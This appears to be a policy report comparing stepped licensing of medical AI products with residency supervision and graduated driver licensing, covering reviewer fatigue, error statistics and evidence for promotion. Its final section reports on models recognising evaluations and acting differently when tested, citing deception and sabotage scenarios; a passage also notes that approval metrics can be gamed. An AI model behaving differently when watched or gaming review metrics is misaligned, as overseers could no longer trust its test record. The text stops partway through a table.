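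### Certifying a ceiling

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. A developer would give the body a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passes. A change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its setting can invalidate the certificate, though a minor update might get a faster review.

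The certificate limits the agent's independence but does not show that its work is good. An agent could reliably ask permission before every action and still propose terrible actions. A regulator would therefore need a separate test of competence.

Feng and colleagues' method for measuring autonomy could help set the steps of supervision. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, then offers advice in the one after, and so on until it passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A licensing body could use this to estimate how much supervision a product needs on each task. But the estimate may be too optimistic, because a standby user in a test is probably fresher and more attentive than a doctor with a full clinic.

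### What developers say about trust

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It describes Claude's present limits as "the current stage in an evolving relationship", and Anthropic commits to giving Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Until humans can verify a model's values and abilities, Anthropic wants the model not to undermine legitimate attempts to correct or stop it, and accepts that this may hold back a model that deserved more freedom.

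The document's account of trust is close to ten Cate and Chen's. Trust depends on how well people understand an AI's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both. Autonomy should vary with the type of situation and the level of risk, as it does for a medical resident. But the document sets no levels, thresholds or dates, and leaves the decision to Anthropic. It also mainly covers when a model may rely on its own judgment in general, while a regulator deciding whether a product may renew blood-pressure prescriptions needs a much narrower answer.

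Weber and Taneja designed more specific promotion rules at Pheo. Both developers assume that people can gather sound evidence by checking an AI system's work, which is far from certain.

### What closer supervision achieved in a hospital

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of residency supervision at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each of the 22 senior physicians spent part of the trial joining the residents' rounds on patients already admitted, and part staying away from those rounds but remaining available.

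The teams made about 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the senior physician present and 108 without, a difference that could be due to chance. First-year doctors spoke less on rounds when the senior physician was there, and 72 per cent felt autonomous, compared with 91 per cent when the senior physician was absent.

The trial gives some support to stepping supervision down, since the extra presence of senior physicians reduced residents' independence and had no clear benefit for patients. Senior physicians were still available in the lighter arrangement, so the trial does not show that supervision is useless. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect. A true reduction of 15 per cent, roughly what was observed, would matter a great deal across a country.

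Residents become better doctors by making their own decisions, so a hospital might reasonably accept a little extra risk now. An ordinary deployed model does not improve this way, so loosening its supervision is justified only if it saves time without harming patients.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Approving an AI system's work also differs from supervising a resident because the reviewer usually sees a finished, confident answer before forming her own opinion. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly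 reduce this drop in accuracy.

Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All the doctors could consult a chatbot's recommendations, but for half of them the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

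Both trials used written cases, where a doctor cannot examine the patient and nobody gets hurt. Doctors in a clinic might be more careful, but they might also be more rushed. Either way, a reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI's answer has partly caused it. A clinic could hide the AI's answer until the doctor had recorded her own, but this would take as long as doing the work from scratch, so it is practical only for a sample of cases.

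### How users hand over control

Users in Anthropic's study gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

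This could be sensible, and it resembles the move from direct to indirect supervision. But people who had stopped approving steps would interrupt more anyway, since interrupting is the main control they have left. People who disliked the agent's work probably gave up long before their 750th session. The study also does not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Finally, the agent got more freedom as the user gained experience, whereas a resident gets more freedom because of what her supervisor has learned about her.

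People were less involved in AI agents' work when the tasks were harder. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. In medical residency, by contrast, a complex patient is a reason for closer supervision.

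Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. 1,053 paid professional testers did programming work in a test environment, and at one point the permission request on their screen changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk, but that does not easily explain the decline within a session.

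Real users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take individual steps, most of which were probably harmless, but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans it presented. People seem to pay more attention when they answer a few substantial questions than when they approve dozens of small steps.

These figures undermine a promotion requirement in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, under which people must accept more than 95 per cent of a Junior agent's recommendations. Claude Code would meet the requirement if each command counted as a recommendation, with 97 per cent accepted, but not if each plan did, with 61 per cent. A developer who wanted an agent promoted could raise its score by splitting each decision into smaller requests.

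In response, Anthropic stopped asking for approval at each step by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The decision was reasonable because the check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But it gave the agent more freedom partly because human supervision had failed. Failed supervision is not grounds for promotion on the ladders, so a hospital would not give a resident more independence because her supervisor had stopped paying attention.

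### One doctor and twelve thousand renewals

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can properly check only a limited number of cases a day. Suppose a doctor spends six hours a day reviewing an AI product's prescription renewals. A proper check of the patient's kidney results, other drugs and recent notes takes her three minutes, so she can do 120 a day. The product makes a harmful error in one renewal in 200, and a proper check catches 80 per cent of those errors. As the clinic grows, she still properly checks 120 randomly chosen renewals a day and signs the rest unread.

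| Renewals a day | Time available for each | Share she reads properly | Harmful errors | Errors she catches | Errors she signs | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 minutes | 100% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 99.6% |
| 1,200 | 18 seconds | 10% | 6 | 0.48 | 5.52 | 99.96% |
| 12,000 | 1.8 seconds | 1% | 60 | 0.48 | 59.52 | 99.996% |

When the volume grows tenfold, from 120 renewals to 1,200, the number of harmful errors that reach patients grows 46-fold. The doctor still catches about one such error every two days, but every renewal carries her signature. A patient or a court looking at the record could not tell which renewals she had read.

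Her approval rate also rises, as it would if the product had become ten times safer. An overloaded reviewer therefore produces the same record that would justify less review. This is a problem for any scheme that reduces supervision based on reviewers' decisions, as Utah's prescribing pilot does across its three phases.

A better product makes attentive review harder still. If one renewal in 200 contains an error, a doctor who checks 120 a day finds a real error about every two working days. If the developer reduces the rate to one in 2,000, she will go more than three weeks between errors and will have good reason to expect the next renewal to be fine.

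### Keeping the check real

Residency rules limit how much work a trainee can take on. ACGME caps residents' hours at 80 a week, averaged over four weeks, and requires programmes to keep patient-care duties manageable, though each specialty decides what "manageable" means. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue as a risk at its Junior level but sets no limit on an approver's caseload. An AI licence could include such a limit. In the example, once the product passed 120 renewals a day, the clinic would have to hire a second reviewer or slow the product down.

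With that limit, reviewing all 1,200 renewals would take ten doctors, which would be expensive. A clinic that could not afford them should openly move to sampling, if the product's record justifies it, and mark the remaining renewals as unreviewed. The doctor could also catch more errors by choosing riskier cases. If the riskiest tenth of renewals contained half of the errors, reading those 120 would catch 2.4 errors a day, compared with 0.48 for a random 120. She should still review some cases at random, in case the sorting software has misjudged which ones are risky.

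A clinic also has to check whether its reviewer is paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend "seeded checks", in which the clinic plants known errors among the real work. Suppose it plants 40 in a month and the doctor catches 20. If she also found eight real errors, the cases she read probably contained about 16, assuming the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. Without the planted errors, the clinic could not tell whether a low count meant a safe product or a careless reviewer. Errors can be planted without endangering anyone. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command, it changed only the text on the tester's screen, so approving the command did not run it.

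The licence should state what happens when a reviewer does badly on these checks. If she catches only one planted error in twenty, the product is in effect working without prior approval. The regulator should then either reduce her caseload until she can review properly or require the product to meet the standards for working alone.

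## Deciding what evidence earns promotion

A reviewer's signature is weak evidence if she had no time to read what she signed. A licensing body therefore needs better evidence before it lets an AI product work with less checking. Medicine has long relied on examinations and supervised practice. An AI scheme can use both, but each shows less about a product than about a person.

### What exams predict for doctors

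American doctors must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Norcini and colleagues matched the scores of more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists with nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania, according to USMLE (2023). Scores one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one in the top sixth, were associated with 5.51 per cent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), using a method that separates the effects of doctors from those of the hospitals they work in, and found a 6 per cent reduction.

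About 2.7 per cent of the patients in the second study died, so the higher score corresponds to roughly 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. That matters across a country but reveals little about any one doctor. Abulela and colleagues attribute only about 5 per cent of the variation in mortality to differences between physicians and 12 per cent to differences between hospitals.

Both studies came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critic spent nearly 45 minutes on objections to the first one. But other exams show a similar pattern. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes a study of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors who had taken the American Board of Internal Medicine's own exam. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8 per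 cent less likely to die within a week of admission than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak exam results to later disciplinary action.

The ABIM study also found that the ratings residency programmes gave the same doctors at the end of training did not predict deaths or readmissions. Perhaps programmes rate nearly everyone well, or perhaps supervisors notice qualities that don't affect mortality. Either way, a scheme that promotes AI products on supervisors' opinions alone would rely on the kind of evidence that did worse in this study.

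All the American doctors in these studies were already in practice, so the results mostly compare those who passed comfortably with those who barely passed, and give little guidance on where to set the pass mark.

### Questions a model may have seen

A doctor's exam score is meaningful partly because she hasn't seen the questions before, but a language model may have read them in training. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* describes a check in which researchers give a model the first half of an exam question and measure how closely its continuation matches the real second half. Continuations from OpenAI's models were typically only 20 to 25 per cent similar, which suggests little word-for-word memorisation, while several open models showed more signs of it. A close match is strong evidence of memorisation, but a poor match doesn't prove that the question was new to the model.

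Models can also get the right answer without clinical reasoning. According to *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, they beat chance on multiple-choice tests even when given only the options and not the question. Stanford Medicine (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same clinical reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply across leading systems, in some cases by more than a third.

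A regulator could reduce both problems by writing new questions for every sitting and keeping them secret, but it would still have to choose a pass mark. Bergman's proposed mark, the median of recent human candidates, is tougher than the one doctors face, since half of them score below the median and most of those still qualify. But a strong model would easily pass. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. If almost every serious product passes, the regulator has to use the supervised period, not the exam, to judge which of them deserve more freedom. In his interview with Penn LDI, Bergman asks only for "adequate performance on a set patient volume" and doesn't say how many patients that means.

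### From written cases to patients

Exam questions list the symptoms that matter, but in ordinary practice a doctor has to find them by questioning the patient. Most medical exams for AI don't test this stage, taking the patient's history, at which doctors settle most diagnoses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

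Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has been given a harder test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation built from 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system selects questions and tests and determines when to commit to a diagnosis, while a second language model holds the case file and releases information on request. Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

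Leads this large are good evidence that MAI-DxO can reason through a case, but weaker evidence that it would outperform a hospital, because the physicians worked alone and could not call a specialist. The simulated patient is also unusually helpful. Real patients may forget to mention a drug or leave out a symptom that seems embarrassing or unimportant. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients would talk to the system directly.

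Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the full descriptions. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, a lower rate than the group without chatbots.

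In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, often because people had left out important details. Participants then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures well. The models are now old (one was GPT-4o), and the participants were imagining symptoms they didn't have. Newer products may also close some of the gap by leading the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) described a trial, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared an ordinary chatbot with agents designed to prepare people for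 a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. Users answered the survey right after the conversation, so we don't know yet whether their appointments went better.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system on 100 patients with real complaints, who chatted with it before an urgent care visit in Boston. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as the clinic's own, though the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. This is much better evidence for promotion than an exam score, but the patients were a select group. The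 researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or could only use a phone, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

### Testing where the product will work

A good result in Boston may not carry over to another clinic, as hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, built the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 stays at their hospital and reported in 2021 that it did considerably worse than Epic's own figures had suggested. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, so staff would have had many false alarms.

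Local tests can be short if their purpose is to catch common faults. Suppose a clinic's laboratory reports kidney results in units that the product misreads, and this causes errors in one renewal in ten. A doctor who carefully checks 50 renewals has a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error. A small clinic could do this check in a few days, then rely on the combined record of many clinics to estimate how often rarer errors occur.

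### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a doctor properly checks 250 renewals and finds no serious errors. The product may make none, or it may make them so seldom that 250 cases were too few to show one. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that a single case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

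(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. After 250 clean cases, the limit is 1.2 per cent. Drug companies use the same calculation. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller, because finding no liver problems among them would put the true rate below 0.24 per cent.

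AMIE's 100 chats without a safety stop are therefore compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3 per cent. The shortcut works for samples above about 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, and smaller samples need the full formula. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested how well models sort patients' questions by urgency, and the best ones never severely underestimated it. But only 26 of the 300 questions were emergencies. A model that misses one emergency in ten on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all 26 right.

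A regulator also needs to know how often a bad product would pass. If passing requires 250 cases without a serious error, a product that makes such errors in 1 per cent of cases will pass about 8 per cent of the time. A much safer product, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, will pass about 78 per cent of the time, so it will still fail more than a fifth of the time. A longer test would pass fewer bad products but fail more of the safer ones, unless the regulator also allowed a few errors.

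| Test | Chance of passing with a 1% error rate | Chance of passing with a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 cases, no errors allowed | 8% | 78% |
| 250 cases, one error allowed | 29% | 97% |
| 1,000 cases, no errors allowed | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 1,000 cases, three errors allowed | 1% | 98% |

The last of the four tests is the best. It allows three serious errors, but a doctor checks each renewal before it takes effect during this period, and a careful doctor will stop most of the errors. The regulator should also compare these rates with how often doctors make the same errors, which a clinic could measure by having a second doctor check a sample of renewals that colleagues handled without AI.

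The company must not be able to start again whenever it gets a bad result. A product with a 1 per cent error rate has an 8 per cent chance of passing the 250-case test in one attempt, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. Clinical researchers guard against this by registering their trial plans in advance. An AI scheme could likewise require the company to declare the number of cases and the pass mark before it begins, and to report abandoned attempts.

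### Two hundred and fifty cases of what?

The calculation treats every case as an independent draw from the same mix of patients, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. A product that misreads one kind of lab report will misread it every time, and 250 healthy patients on the same blood-pressure drug may never produce such a report. Those patients therefore give the regulator much less information than 250 varied patients would.

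If a company spreads 250 cases evenly over 190 drugs, roughly the number in Utah's pilot, each drug gets barely more than one case. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent for every drug separately, the company would need 300 error-free cases for each, or 57,000 in all. In practice, a few common drugs would account for most of the cases, and some drugs on the list might not appear at all.

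A sensible compromise is to group drugs by how a renewal could go wrong. Drugs that require a recent kidney test could share one track record, since the product has to perform the same check for each. Drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy would share another. The grouping is a medical judgment and could be mistaken, but it is safer than a single total, which would count successful renewals of cholesterol tablets as evidence that the product can safely renew blood thinners.

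A clean record also depends on how thorough the review was. If the reviewer catches only half of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 2.4 per cent instead of 1.2. She also can't catch harm that appears later. If she reviews a prescription renewal the same day, she will record a success even if the drug damages the patient's kidneys over the next two months.

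### When reviewers see only a sample

Evidence accumulates more slowly after promotion because reviewers see fewer cases. Suppose a product handles 1,000 renewals a month with a serious error rate of 0.1 per cent, and a doctor checks a random 5 per cent of them. The product makes about one serious error a month, and the doctor has a one in twenty chance of checking it. On average, she will see one error every 20 months, while about 19 others reach patients unchecked.

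The clinic would also learn little from her clean record if the product were worse. She checks 600 renewals a year, so finding no errors puts an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the error rate. A product that made four serious errors a month would still have about a 9 per cent chance of a clean year. Random sampling is good for confirming that a product has not become dreadful, but to find individual errors a clinic has to check other sources, such as emergency admissions and complaints from pharmacists.

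### Disasters and millions of miles

For very rare harms, the amount of evidence needed becomes enormous. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they matched this rate. The figure again follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

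Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered that distance. Its analysis includes more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo estimates that this second reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

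An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo overall. It covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars had a higher rate than human drivers, which a regulator there would have missed by looking only at the total.

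Waymo's record also has limits as evidence for promotion. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would perform on unmapped country lanes. Even 270 million miles are too few to establish whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, who would cause only about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. There is much less data for individual cities, such as Atlanta, which accounts for 8.6 million miles. Human drivers might have had about two serious crashes over that distance if the rate were the same in every city.

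Waymo could gather this evidence only because regulators let its cars carry passengers before the evidence existed. Prescribing products face the same difficulty. To show that a product causes a disaster less than once in ten million renewals, a company would need 30 million renewals without one. At 1,000 renewals a month, that would take one clinic 2,500 years and a network of 1,000 such clinics two and a half years.

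Companies can get evidence sooner by also counting less serious events that have the same causes as the serious ones. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and there were enough of these crashes to measure long before there were enough serious ones. A prescribing company could count wrong doses that a pharmacist caught. But a faulty update might cause a disaster without such warnings, which is another reason to release updates to a few clinics first.

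### Agreement and correctness

These calculations assume that someone can tell whether a case went wrong. Many schemes use an easier measure, the concordance rate, which is the share of cases in which the product and a human reviewer make the same decision. A high rate can be nearly useless as evidence when most decisions are easy. If 990 of every 1,000 renewals should go through, a product that approves everything will agree with a perfect doctor 99 per cent of the time but miss all ten patients who needed a different decision. A regulator should therefore ask separately how often the product approves renewals that should go through and how often it stops those that shouldn't.

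Reviewers also make mistakes, so a product's concordance falls when it is right and the reviewer is wrong. Suppose a doctor makes the correct yes-or-no decision 95 per cent of the time. A product that is right 99 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to hers, will agree with her in only about 94 per cent of cases. A second product that copies her decisions, errors included, will always agree with her but be right only 95 per cent of the time. If promotion required 98 per cent concordance, only the second, less accurate product would qualify.

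Besides settling disagreements between the product and the doctor, a panel should judge a random sample of the cases on which they agreed, because they may be wrong together. It should judge these cases without knowing what either decided. For some cases, the clinic can wait for the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' charts eight weeks after their visits and found the final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90 per cent of cases and among its top three in 75 per cent. This check was not fully independent, because the patients' clinicians had received AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses.

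### How a record goes out of date

A product can earn its track record with one model and then switch to another. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 models on sorting reports of patient safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were both very accurate, but on passing ambiguous cases to a human, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 per cent and GPT-5 only 12.8 per cent. A company that moved back to the older model to save money could make its product much more dangerous without a visible change in accuracy. Cases from before a model change may therefore be very weak evidence of how the product escalates now.

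The users can change while the software stays the same. AMIE's record comes from patients who chatted on a computer and whose main language was English, so it would be weak support for letting AMIE work alone with people who type short messages on a phone in their second language. Returning patients may also learn which answers get a prescription quickly. A patient who mentioned dizziness and had to wait three days for a doctor may say next time that she feels fine. The product's escalation rate would then fall because patients were hiding symptoms.

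### Why residents earn trust with fewer cases

Hospitals promote human trainees on far smaller numbers than these. A resident who has performed 30 lumbar punctures without a serious complication has shown only that her rate of serious complications is probably below 10 per cent. That doesn't rule out a rate of 9 per cent, which no hospital would accept, yet her supervisors may reasonably let her work alone.

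They can do so because they know that thousands of people with similar training have gone on to perform the procedure, and that very few turned out to be dangerous. Suppose that 5 per cent of trainees make serious errors in 1 per cent of cases, and the other 95 per cent do so in 0.1 per cent. A trainee who completes 250 cases without a serious error then has only about a 1 in 180 chance of having the higher error rate. If a regulator knows so little about a new AI product that it considers the two rates equally likely, a product with the same record has about a 1 in 11 chance of having the higher rate.

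Supervisors can also look beyond a resident's results and ask why she chose a particular drug. A good answer suggests that she would cope with a slightly different patient. A model can give a good answer too, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision. A resident is likely to notice when a case is unusual, and nurses and colleagues may notice if she doesn't. If everyone has misjudged her, the harm is mostly limited to her own patients.

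A licensing body can build up some of this background knowledge for AI. If it published the full record of every product it had licensed, including the failures, later regulators would know how often products with 250 clean cases had turned out badly. The licensing body could also test a product far more harshly than a hospital would test a resident, because a computer can present 10,000 invented patients in an afternoon, each with a hidden reason the drug should be refused. A product that caught nearly all of these reasons would deserve more trust than its clean cases alone could justify, provided it behaved the same way with real patients. That is less certain if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

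## The first period of work without supervision

Under every stepped licence, the supervisor eventually stops checking work before it takes effect. Road safety researchers have studied this change closely, because millions of teenagers go through it and police record many of their crashes. Their findings are a useful guide to what may happen after an AI product starts working without supervision. AI adds a further problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

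### The stages of a driving licence

Graduated driver licensing has a learner stage, an intermediate stage and a full licence. A learner may drive only with a supervising adult. At the intermediate stage a teenager may drive alone, but the law limits driving at night, carrying young passengers, or both. California limits night driving and bans most passengers under 20 for the first year. The full licence removes these limits.

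All 50 states and Washington, D.C., adopted graduated driver licensing laws between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that North American schemes generally lengthened the learner period from a few weeks to six months or more.

The intermediate stage is the most useful part of graduated licensing for AI. The driver is no longer supervised, so the rules reduce the danger by limiting when she drives and who rides with her. A police officer can enforce a night limit without judging how well she drives.

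### When the supervisor gets out of the car

Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and followed them from the learner stage into their first year of driving alone. In their first three months of driving alone, their rate of crashes and near misses was eight times as high as in their last three months as learners. The group was small, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes the same pattern, with crash risk peaking immediately after licensing.

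The risk then falls quickly. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers through this period and reported changes in their skill, their thrill-seeking and how they felt about their status as drivers. The study was qualitative, so it could not measure how much each change contributed to the fall in risk.

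Several things change at once when the supervisor leaves. A teenage driver no longer has someone beside her to tell her to brake. She may drive faster because no parent is watching. She also chooses her own trips, which may be harder than the ones a cautious parent picked for practice.

Losing the supervisor's corrections could by itself cause a large jump in harm. Suppose an AI product proposes a harmful renewal once in 200 cases, and a reviewing doctor stops 80 per cent of them. One patient in 1,000 then receives a harmful prescription. After promotion the figure is one in 200, five times as high, although the product has not changed. A regulator should therefore base promotion on what the product proposed before the doctor corrected it, because the harm that reached patients also reflects the doctor's corrections.

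A good supervised record is thus a poor predictor of how safely someone will drive in their first months alone. It may still help to rank people, because the jump in crash risk is an average over all new drivers, and careful learners may well remain safer than careless ones. *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration* cites evidence that longer practice as a learner makes later solo driving safer, but *Learning to Drive Safely* concludes that supervised practice and training have not solved the problem of high early crash rates. Both can be true if practice lowers the risk throughout solo driving but the risk is still highest at the start.

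Better training might shrink the peak, but the evidence is still weak. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial for 999 learners in Pennsylvania. One group gets professional lessons on the road, another gets online training in spotting hazards, and a control group takes an online safety course that does not cover hazard skills. The researchers planned to follow the teenagers for six months after they got their licences.

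### Fewer deaths at sixteen, more at eighteen

There is much more evidence about the intermediate limits. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) is a Cochrane review of 34 studies. According to its summary, every study reported fewer crashes. The size of the reduction varied, and the reviewers could not determine which parts of the schemes reduced crashes most.

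Later studies suggest that the limits on exposure help prevent crashes. According to an NIH summary of three studies it funded, graduated licensing reduced the rate of fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds by 8 to 14 per cent. The reductions were greatest in states that also had other restrictions on young drivers, such as limits on night driving and teenage passengers.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared fatal crash rates under strong and weak laws between 1996 and 2007. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, the rate was 30 per cent lower under laws rated "good" and 11 per cent lower under laws rated "fair" than under those rated "poor". States chose their own laws, so those with strict licensing might also have had better roads or stricter policing. The study accounted for some of this by using the crash rate of drivers aged 30 to 59 as a control.

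*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed quarterly national figures from 1986 to 2007. Graduated licensing was associated with 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12 per cent more among 18-year-olds, to whom the restrictions no longer applied, according to *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health.

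A 12 per cent rise in fatal crashes among 18-year-olds could cancel much of a 26 per cent fall among 16-year-olds, because more people drive at 18 than at 16. If 16-year-olds would otherwise have had 100 fatal crashes and 18-year-olds 200, the scheme would prevent 26 and add 24.

Some teenagers may wait to get a licence until they turn 18, when many states let them skip the stages. Others may go through the stages but reach 18 with less experience of driving alone at night or with friends in the car. National crash figures cannot separate these explanations. The study also measured crashes per head of population, so some of the fall at 16 may reflect teenagers driving less.

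Limits on exposure can protect people after supervision ends, but they may also postpone some of the danger. This is a bigger concern for AI because a new driver improves during the restricted months, while a deployed model usually doesn't. The restricted period is therefore useful only if people spend it looking for faults. If a regulator lifts the limits on a medical model after a year in which nobody looked, the same faults will reach more patients.

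### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and find signs of it in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, or in its internal activity.

In system cards, their technical reports on a model's abilities and safety, developers describe signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised tests and sometimes told the researchers. Models released in 2026 did this more often than their predecessors.

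For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial scenarios. OpenAI separately replayed tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. Anthropic studied its Claude models with tools that read their internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

| Model | Setting | Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of cases |
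|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios | Mentioned in written reasoning | 27.7% |
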